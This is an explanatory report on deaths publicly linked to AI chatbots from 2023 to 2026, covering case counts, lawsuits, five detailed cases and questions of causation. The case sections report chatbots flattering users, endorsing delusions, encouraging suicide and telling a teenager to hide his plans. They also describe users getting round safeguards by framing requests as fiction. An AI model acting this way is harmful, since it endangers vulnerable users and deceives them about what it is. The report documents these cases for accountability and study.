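# Deaths publicly attributed to AI chatbots since 2023

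## Which deaths have been attributed to chatbots, and how many are there?

Since March 2023, relatives, lawyers, police forces and journalists in several countries have publicly linked deaths to conversations with AI chatbots, computer programs that respond in ordinary language. The widely reported cases totaled about 41 deaths by 1 December 2026. About 18 of those were suicides of people who had used a chatbot, so counting only suicides would cut the total by more than half.

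The cases involve two kinds of chatbot. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, Chai and Replika, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are designed for all kinds of tasks, but people also use them as companions. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), an American law firm that sues technology companies, describes seven people who started using ChatGPT for things like schoolwork, recipes and translation and later came to rely on it as a confidant or guide.

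People confide in chatbots because chatbots answer at any hour, show no impatience and write fluently enough that many users come to think of them as people. Some versions also keep personal details from one conversation to the next. The risk raised most often in the lawsuits is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, which can be dangerous when that user is suicidal or deluded. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for the families argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and sycophancy in ways that foster dependency. No court had tested that claim when they made it.

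An attributed death is one that a family, lawyer, police force or news report has publicly linked to a chatbot. The link may be unproven, and a court or coroner need not have blamed the chatbot.

### The running count

The figure of 41 covers deaths that came to public notice between March 2023 and 1 December 2026. It includes both chatbot users who died and people whom users killed. Two deaths in one incident count as two.

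Under those rules, the count includes 22 users, 18 of whom died by suicide and four in other ways. It also includes 19 people whom users killed or are accused of killing.

The table lists those 22 deaths, with the suicides first and the four others last. A dash means the reports behind the count mention no lawsuit.

| Date of death | Age | Country | Chatbot | Who made the link | Suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
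| March 2023 (reported) | 30s | Belgium | Chai | Widow | — |
| November 2023 | 13 | US | Character.AI | Parents | Yes |
| February 2024 | 14 | US | Character.AI | Mother (Setzer) | Yes |
| January 2025 | 37 | US | ChatGPT | Police (Livelsberger) | — |
| February 2025 | 29 | US | ChatGPT | Parents | — |
| April 2025 | 16 | US | ChatGPT | Parents (Raine) | Yes |
| June 2025 | 17 | US | ChatGPT | Father (Lacey) | Yes |
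| June 2025 | 29 | US | ChatGPT | Plaintiffs in a suit | Yes |
| July 2025 | 23 | US | ChatGPT | Parents (Shamblin) | Yes |
| August 2025 | 26 | US | ChatGPT | Family (Enneking) | Yes |
| August 2025 | 48 | US | ChatGPT | Wife (Ceccanti) | Yes |
| August 2025 | 56 | US | ChatGPT | News report (Soelberg) | Yes, for his mother's estate |
| October 2025 | 36 | US | Gemini | Father (Gavalas) | Yes |
| November 2025 (found) | 40 | US | ChatGPT | Mother (Gordon) | Yes |
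| 2025 | 24 | Canada | ChatGPT | Mother | Yes |
| March 2026 (two deaths) | 18, 20 | India | ChatGPT | Police | — |
| April 2026 | 15 | Lebanon | ChatGPT | Parents (Habib) | Yes |
| March 2025 | 76 | US | Meta persona | News report (Wongbandue) | — |
| April 2025 | 35 | US | ChatGPT | News report | — |
| May 2025 | 19 | US | ChatGPT | News report | Yes |
| February 2026 | 31 | US | ChatGPT | Parents | Yes |

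Seventeen of the 22 people who died were adults, although the public debate has focused mostly on teenagers. One of the adults was Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) tells his story through his former partner. Of the 22 deaths, 17 have been attributed to ChatGPT and three to companion apps. These counts are weak evidence of which product is more dangerous, since ChatGPT has far more users.

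### Encouragement and information

The accusations in the table differ widely. In many of the suicide cases, relatives allege that the chatbot encouraged the suicide or endorsed a delusion that led to it. The Belgian widow made such a claim in 2023, as did Jonathan Gavalas's father in his suit against Google.

In other cases, the chatbot allegedly only supplied information. Police in Surat, India, said two young women who died in March 2026 had used ChatGPT to look up ways to end their lives. Las Vegas police said Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who shot himself in January 2025 just before his vehicle exploded, had used a chatbot to search for information on explosives and firearms. In Seoul, prosecutors charged a woman with murdering two men, and police alleged she had asked ChatGPT whether drugs and alcohol together could kill. A search engine could have served much the same purpose in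 all three cases. Excluding the three suicides in Surat and Las Vegas reduces the total from 18 to 15.

Several cases do not fit neatly into these categories. Lawyers for the Lacey and Enneking families allege that chatbots provided both emotional validation and practical help. In the case of the woman who died in February 2025, the chatbot suggested that she seek more support but could not alert anyone who might step in.

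According to Tech Justice Law (2026), ChatGPT, unprompted, led Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The advocacy group represents his family with Social Media Victims Law Center. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter that looks for requests about methods would detect little in conversations like these.

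### Deaths other than suicide

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had begun having spells of confusion, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The persona's messages repeatedly assured him that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell in New Jersey while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died in March 2025 after three days on life support.

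A 19-year-old American died of an overdose in May 2025. His chat records show that he had relied on ChatGPT for drug guidance for several years, that some of its replies encouraged dangerous use, and that he was asking it about drugs on the night he died. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) mentions his mother's suit, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, among earlier complaints.

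In April 2025, police shot and killed a 35-year-old man as he ran at them with a knife. He had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and had believed that a conscious being called Juliet lived in ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had killed her. Some reports treat his death as a suicide because he had told the chatbot he would die that day. If it is counted that way, there are 19 suicides and three other deaths.

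In the fourth case, a 31-year-old Chinese woman living in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026, after asking ChatGPT about lowering the dose of her medicine. The case involves neither suicidal thoughts nor delusion. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. They argue that this was practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

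### People killed by users

The 19 people in this group died in eight cases. Eight of them died in one case, the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits by families of the injured and the dead, who allege that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police and that ChatGPT is defective. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports further suits alleging that public relations executives overrode a safety team that wanted to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. The count treats all eight of the reported dead as victims, but published totals do not always make clear whether they include the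 shooter. If the eight include the shooter, the group falls to 18.

The other cases involve one or two deaths each:

- A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, after allegedly asking ChatGPT about weapons and timing.
- A man in Maine killed his wife in February 2025. A forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine.
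- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025 before taking his own life, so one incident adds a death to two of the groups.
- An 18-year-old in Wales murdered his mother in October 2025. He had got answers about weapons from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek by saying that he was writing a book.
- The two men in Seoul died in January and February 2026.
- Two doctoral students at the University of South Florida died in April 2026, and prosecutors cite the suspect's questions to ChatGPT.
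- A Massachusetts teenager faces charges over the deaths of his mother and brother in August 2026. Officials say he had asked ChatGPT for stories about killing his family.

In most of these cases, the chat log is evidence of planning, as a search history might be. The Maine and Soelberg cases are the only ones in which the alleged link between the chatbot and the death is a delusion about the victim. Adding all 19 to the suicides would increase the total but make its meaning much less clear.

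### The number of lawsuits

Lawsuits provide a second count, which has grown faster. Many are wrongful death suits, civil cases in which relatives or an estate claim that the defendant's fault caused a death. The first against an AI company was filed in October 2024 over the death of Sewell Setzer and named Character.AI and Google. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raine family, the first against OpenAI was filed in August 2025.

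Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died. The other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, are suing over delusions, lost money and damaged relationships.

By February 2026 a California judge had grouped the state cases, but sources still gave different counts. The court's order of 3 February lists 12. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) gave 13, probably because the plaintiffs' lawyers had emailed the court a list with one more case. The judge excluded that case for lack of proper notice. In March, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) described an initial batch of 10.

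On 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits were pending and that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). This is the latest overall total, but it is out of date. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, and the parents of the Seattle woman sued later that month. Those five alone would bring the total close to 30. The July estimate may also leave out the Tumbler Ridge suits filed in April, which are in federal court.

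None of these figures is a number of deaths. Of the four suits filed on 14 October, the Habib case concerns a death, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say they are recovering from psychosis, and the fourth plaintiff is James Gates. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days that week, but eight came from state attorneys general and one was a proposed class action over children's data.

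Two plaintiffs in the summer's lawsuits also survived. One, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The other, a Florida pastor, says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

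In a November suit against Google, the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina allege that she planned her suicide and funeral with Google's AI on a school laptop. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged a document, the school told her parents, and her father intervened. The article mentions no death, so the suit does not add to the count. She used the AI in Google's search engine because the school had blocked the Gemini app. Google said that it was reviewing the claims and that the feature has safeguards against self-harm.

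### Why tallies lag and differ

Fifteen of the 22 users in the table died in 2025 and four in 2026. These deaths often become public long after they happen, so the lower count for 2026 isn't evidence of a decline. The parents of the woman who died in February 2025 found her conversations five months later. The Canadian woman also died in 2025, and her mother sued on 11 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Some deaths' links to chatbots will never become public. Amaurie Lacey had deleted most of his chats, according to his family's lawyers, and the one at the centre of the suit was among the few he left.

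Geography also distorts the count. Thirteen of the 17 ChatGPT users in the table died in the United States, but less than a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users were there in August 2025 (67.7 million of over 700 million), according to the families' petition. American users may differ in some relevant way, but the likelier explanation is that American families can sue in courts that publish their complaints, and that reporters read them. A similar death in a country without such suits may never reach an English-language list.

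Lists also differ in what they count as one incident. The 41 deaths occurred in 28 incidents. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) counts all seven of the November 2025 lawsuits as a single incident, although they concern seven people in different places, four of whom died.

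## What happened in the best-documented cases?

Five of these deaths are documented well enough, through chat text, court papers or interviews, to compare the family's account with the company's. In each case, the public has read only the messages that someone chose to release, and the rest of the conversation may give a different impression.

### The Belgian man who talked to "Eliza"

The Belgian newspaper La Libre calls the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children. He was a health researcher in his thirties. In La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), Claire says his troubles began about two years before his death, when he put his doctorate aside and started reading obsessively about climate change. He became very religious, withdrew from his family and came to believe that only technology could prevent disaster.

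In his last six weeks he talked to Eliza, the default character on the companion app Chai. Claire compares Eliza to a drug he took morning and evening. She read the conversations only after his death and showed them to La Libre. According to the newspaper, Eliza never contradicted him and agreed with almost all his reasoning. When he worried about his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Claire says he eventually offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI.

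He also told Eliza about his suicidal thoughts, and it did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*. In their last exchange it asked why he hadn't acted sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it.

Pierre had been struggling before he found the app. A year earlier, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency room, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything. But Claire is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees.

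Other journalists could not check this, as Tim Verheyden, a reporter at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, explains in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023). VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks. When VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had been psychotic or on medication, the intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT dropped the interview. Verheyden argues that the published excerpt shows, at most, that the chatbot did not stop him. That seems to understate the chatbot's role, since it asked a suicidal man whether he still wanted to join it. But he is right that nobody independent has compared the six weeks of messages with Pierre's medical history.

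It was also unclear who or what had written Eliza's messages. Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI expert who put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected human manipulation. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that hobbyists could feed scraps of real human conversation into Chai's characters. Chai's founders gave a simpler explanation in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023). They had further trained GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI. Co-founder Thomas Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. A model trained that way could have produced declarations of love without any human writing them.

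Chai did not deny that the conversations had happened. Its other founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" to add a notice offering help whenever a user mentions suicide. Rianlan told De Standaard that the company was very small and had never meant to harm anyone (*Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide*, 2023). Before Chai added the notice, the newspaper's reporters posed as a depressed user, and a Chai character told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. Their test supports Claire's description of the app, though they used a character they had created, not Eliza.

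### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer, a schoolboy in Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He died on 28 February 2024. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany.

His mother, Megan Garcia, describes the intervening ten months in her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024). By early summer he was spending much of his time alone in his room and had quit the school's junior basketball team. His school cited him six times for arriving late because he could not wake up. Late in the year he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version of Character.AI with a card meant for snacks. A therapist saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less social media. Neither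 the therapist nor his parents knew what he was doing on Character.AI.

Garcia alleges that the company designed its characters to pass for real people, marketed them to children and gave no adequate warning. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until about July 2024. She also alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with her son, although he had mentioned his age in the chats.

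Her most serious allegation about suicide concerns a conversation before the final one. After Sewell said he was suicidal, the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. He said he was considering something but was unsure. The character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

The New York Times' *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024) quotes a more protective exchange with the same character. Sewell said he sometimes thought about killing himself, and Daenerys answered, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." Both excerpts can be genuine, because a role-playing model continues whatever scene it is in, and ten months of scenes will contain material for either side. Even here, the chatbot stayed in character as a frightened lover. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia objects to such replies because the chatbot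 never told her son that it was not human and that he should talk to a person.

The two accounts also differ on what Sewell believed. Garcia's lawyers write that he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. The New York Times reported that he knew he was talking to a language model. If the newspaper is right, that weakens the claim that Character.AI deceived him, but not the claim that it made him dependent. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart.

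The dispute over the last exchange concerns the word "home". On 23 February his parents took his phone away after trouble at school. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys in a message that he would come home to her. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, quotes the messages that followed, taking Garcia's version of the facts as true for the purpose of argument. The character replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He took his life moments later.

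Garcia reads this as the chatbot urging her son to die. But neither he nor the chatbot mentioned death in that exchange, and he had just spent five days cut off from the character, so the words could also describe a reunion. In an earlier conversation, which the court also quotes, he had told Daenerys that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you", so coming back was then something he would do alive. But in the conversation that The New York Times quotes, he had also suggested that they could "die together and be free together". A person who remembered both conversations would have had good reason to ask what he meant by home. Character.AI has not disclosed how much of either conversation the model could still use.

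The evidence has other gaps. A detective found the app open on Sewell's phone, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), an article on the website of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia. Her lawyers attached a full transcript of one conversation to the complaint, along with screenshots of others. Some of the character's messages are labelled "edited", because users can rewrite what a character says. The lawyers suggest that the original wording may have been worse, but it may equally have been milder. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that her lawyers had read further messages from her son's last minutes, but that she had not because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

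In court, Character.AI mainly argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims and that its app was not a "product" under product liability law, which covers defective goods. Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology, argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. None of these arguments depends on what the characters wrote. The parties had settled by January 2026, as Legal Newsline reported, so no jury heard either side's account of the conversations.

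### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. He had lost his place on the school basketball team, and a worsening bowel condition had led him to switch to online classes. After he died on 11 April 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone and quoted them at length in the complaint they filed that August.

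In their account, ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January it also gave him information about methods. He told ChatGPT about several attempts he made in March and April, and it advised him more than once to get medical attention. But when he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to hide it. It also discouraged him from confiding in his mother, told him that his brother knew only the side of him he had chosen to show, and helped him draft a suicide note.

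OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. His parents allege that this happened because OpenAI had removed a safeguard that would have cut off such conversations automatically and had instructed the model to assume users had good intentions.

OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. According to the company:

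- ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".
- He had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used ChatGPT, by his own account in the chats.
- He got information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website devoted to the subject.
- He told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.
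- He got around the safeguards by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character, and he broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Both sides draw on the same log, and their accounts are largely compatible. A hundred referrals in about seven months is a lot, roughly one every two days, but we can't infer from that count what ChatGPT wrote in the messages between them. A helpline number does little good if a later reply advises the boy to hide his plans from his family. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to how much difference ChatGPT made, but they don't contradict his parents' account of what it wrote.

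The argument about the terms of use is weaker, because it amounts to blaming a suicidal teenager for being suicidal while using the product. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to behave. He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT was still offering to help with a suicide note. As for the fictional character, the parents' complaint contains a message in which ChatGPT itself suggested that it could discuss the subject for a story.

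OpenAI had already conceded part of the parents' case in a statement published on the day they sued and quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The company wrote that ChatGPT was trained to direct people to professional help, but that "there have been moments where our systems did not behave as intended". It said the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

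This admission matters because the lawsuits concern long conversations. Safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer protect the heaviest users least, and people who have come to rely on a chatbot are likely to be heavy users. This weakening would also explain why Adam's log contains both a hundred referrals and the messages his parents quote. OpenAI did not say this had happened in Adam's case, and it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether the replies got worse as the conversations went on.

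### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, worked in marketing and program management for technology companies until 2021. After his divorce in 2018 he moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police reports from late 2018 onward describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. On 5 August 2025 police found both of them dead at the house. Medical examiners ruled that he had killed his mother, who was 83, and then himself.

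Much of what is known about Soelberg's use of ChatGPT comes from videos about chatbots that he posted on Instagram and YouTube from October 2024. Many of them showed his own conversations. He called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend and expected to meet it again in the afterlife.

In the replies he posted, ChatGPT endorsed his suspicions and added to them. When he suspected that new packaging on a vodka bottle meant someone was trying to poison him, it answered that this fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It put his risk of being deluded at "near zero". It told him it believed his claim that his mother had put drugs in his car's air vents. It claimed to find symbols for his mother and a demon on a Chinese restaurant receipt, and reportedly suggested ways to test whether his mother was a spy. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who reviewed the chats, recognized common psychotic themes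 of persecution and of having a special mission.

Soelberg's drinking and suicide attempts began years before he started using ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of his mother's estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT elaborated on his suspicions, with his mother at the centre, and built "a universe that became Stein-Erik's entire life". The posted conversations contain no discussion of killing her. The bank says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete history, which leaves open what he discussed with ChatGPT in the last days. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it would review the filings, and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress and calm such conversations down.

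Soelberg's estate is suing separately from that of his mother, Adams, because each estate can claim only for the death of the person it represents. OpenAI can accuse Soelberg of misusing ChatGPT or breaking its terms, as it accused Adam Raine, but it can hardly accuse Adams, who was the subject of the conversations and took no part in them. The estates may even be opponents on how much blame Soelberg bears, since any blame assigned to him helps OpenAI against both of them, and his mother's estate has no reason to defend him.

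### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, used a general-purpose chatbot for the shortest time of the people described here. According to the suit his father filed in March 2026, Gavalas started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and planning trips. He died on 2 October.

His father alleges that within those two months Gemini persuaded him that it was his conscious AI wife, that she was a captive and that federal agents were pursuing him. He thought he was carrying out a secret plan to free her. In late September he went to the area around Miami International Airport, armed and prepared for an attack that could have killed many people, but the truck he was waiting for never came. Gemini then allegedly presented his death as the way to be with her, much as Eliza had promised Pierre that they would live together in paradise.

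Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google also conceded that its models are not perfect. This response resembles OpenAI's answer to the Raines, and it has a further weakness, because Gavalas already knew that Gemini was an AI. His delusion was that the AI was conscious and in love with him, and a reminder that it was software would not necessarily have dispelled that belief. His father's lawyers have quoted extensively from the chats, but their excerpts give little idea of how often Gemini broke character or what it wrote when it resumed.

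### How the five cases compare

| Person | Type of chatbot | Age | Main allegation | Earlier difficulties | Public part of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pierre" | Companion | Adult | Delusion and dependence | Crisis a year before he used it | Short excerpts; La Libre had access to the chats |
| Sewell Setzer | Companion | Minor | Emotional dependence | Anxiety and mood disorder, diagnosed during use | One full conversation and screenshots |
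| Adam Raine | General-purpose | Minor | Dependence and information | Years of suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI | Excerpts from both sides; the rest under seal |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | General-purpose | Adult | Delusion | Heavy drinking and suicide attempts since 2018 | Conversations he posted himself |
| Jonathan Gavalas | General-purpose | Adult | Delusion and dependence | None reported | Excerpts chosen by his father's lawyers |

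Raine, Soelberg and Gavalas all came to use general-purpose chatbots as companions, so the type of product makes little difference here. The cases differ more clearly by age. The families of the two minors allege dependence on the chatbot but not delusion, while all three adults held delusions that the chatbot is said to have reinforced. With only five cases, this difference could be chance. Information about suicide methods is central only to the Raine case.

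The companies' best factual argument is that the users' troubles began before they used the chatbot. This argument is strongest for Soelberg and, if OpenAI describes the log fairly, for Raine. It is harder to make for Gavalas and for Setzer, whose known decline began after he started using Character.AI. The companies hold the most complete records. In all five cases, the public cannot read every message in which the chatbot resisted the user, or every message in which it went along.

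## Can it be shown that a chatbot caused a death?

Families can sometimes make a strong case that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. It is much harder to prove that the person would have lived without it, and nobody has measured whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

### Evidence in a single case

The statement that a chatbot caused a death combines four claims, and most of the available evidence bears on the easier ones.

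| Claim | Chat logs | Medical history | Expert testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person used the chatbot | Usually prove it, unless the user deleted them | Rarely mentions it | Can authenticate or recover records |
| The chatbot responded badly | Show its exact words, if the log is complete | Shows how vulnerable the user was | Can compare the replies with good clinical practice |
| The responses contributed to the death | Show timing, and whether the user acted on a reply | Shows other causes, and whether the decline began before the use | Can reconstruct the person's state of mind |
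| The person would otherwise have lived | Cannot show it | Gives a rough idea of the earlier risk | Can offer an informed opinion |

Whether a reply was bad is partly a matter of judgment. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. They would presumably agree more often about a reply that advises a suicidal boy to hide his plans.

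The best evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death is a change in the user after one of its replies. If a user hesitates, the chatbot argues against the hesitation, and the user then acts, the log shows something close to persuasion. Timing alone is weaker evidence, since people may turn to a chatbot more often because their condition is getting worse.

It can be hard to tell whether a user's isolation and lost sleep contributed to the death independently or resulted from heavy chatbot use. Adam Raine's parents, for instance, blame his isolation on ChatGPT. Medical and school records from before he used it are therefore more useful than records from his last months.

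OpenAI told the court that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A chat log cannot show that, because it doesn't record what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI's main argument is that he had been at risk for years, which the chats can show.

But even people at high risk usually survive. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. A long history of suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't show that someone would have died without the chatbot. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused the death either,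 since some people at high risk die without using one.

The answer depends on how much the chatbot's replies multiplied the risk of death. If they multiplied it by *r*, then (*r* − 1)/*r* of the deaths among people who received such replies would not otherwise have happened. That is a third of the deaths when *r* is 1.5 and half when *r* is 2. So without other evidence about the individual, the replies are more likely than not to have caused the death only if they more than doubled the risk. American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Nobody has measured *r* for chatbots, so a family has to rely on the details of its own case.

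### The legal tests

Civil courts usually ask whether the death would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, a test called "but-for" causation. The family only has to show that, more likely than not, it wouldn't have.

California, where a judge has grouped the state cases against OpenAI, uses a test that sounds easier to meet. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the state's supreme court held in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) that a negligent defendant must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one, so a family can win even if the user had other serious problems. But a family will normally lose if the user would have died anyway, because California courts don't usually count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened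 without it.

Both tests compare the chatbot with one that did not have the alleged fault. The defendant may therefore argue that the user would have ignored a better warning or found the same information elsewhere, and the family must say what the chatbot should have done. The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a user in crisis may itself do harm. A jury would have to decide whether ending the conversations would have led Adam to turn to his family or left him more alone.

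Another obstacle is that American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a deliberate choice that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. The exceptions vary by state. A defendant may still be liable if its wrong left the person unable to control their actions, or if it had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Some courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the death.

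Cases involving delusion, such as Jonathan Gavalas's, fit the loss-of-control exception fairly well, if his father can prove that Gemini produced the delusion. When the person was suicidal but not deluded, the family will probably argue that the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI can hardly call Adam's suicide unforeseeable when its own system had flagged his messages. Its better reply is that, unlike a hospital, it cannot watch or restrain anyone.

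A broader defense is that suicide has many causes and technology is a convenient one to blame. Techdirt's *Human Problems*, an opinion article that discusses the Setzer case, calls AI the latest technological scapegoat and suicide "a complex, deeply human problem". This complexity is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot was the sole cause of any death, but the families don't have to prove that it was. Their best argument is that because suicide has many causes, a persuasive AI companion has many opportunities to make things worse.

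### What collections of cases add

Collecting more cases does not necessarily provide better evidence about any of them. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyzed 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases of psychiatric harm. It recorded what the articles reported without checking whether it was true.

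Of the 61 articles coded for type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony and seven on lawsuits. Only one relied on police or medical documents. The most common causal term was "alleged", in 33 of 61 articles, followed by "contributed to" in 14. Five articles used "caused", and only one of those five relied on chat logs. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half gave no clear information about the person's mental health history.

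The percentages in this review count articles rather than people, so a death that ten newspapers covered can count ten times. The abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the review found only 36 cases in total, so the 61 must be articles. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This difference doesn't show whether teenagers are in greater danger, because it may only reflect how seldom newspapers report on teenagers who survive.

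Journalists don't select the reports that users and relatives submit themselves, but those reports are selected in other ways. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four, all second-hand, mentioned a death by suicide.

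The respondents chose to report harm to a group that collects such reports, so the sample cannot show how common harm is, and the researchers could not verify the accounts. Medical information is poorest in the second-hand reports, which include all four suicides. Only eight of these 90 reports mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 52 of the 95 first-hand ones, probably because the form for relatives did not ask about it.

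The dates are more suggestive. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had made it excessively sycophantic. ChatGPT also began to draw on earlier conversations that month. The timing fits the theory that these changes did harm, but Morrin and colleagues note that it may only reflect growing use. OpenAI funds other mental health research by two of them.

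### How many deaths would happen anyway

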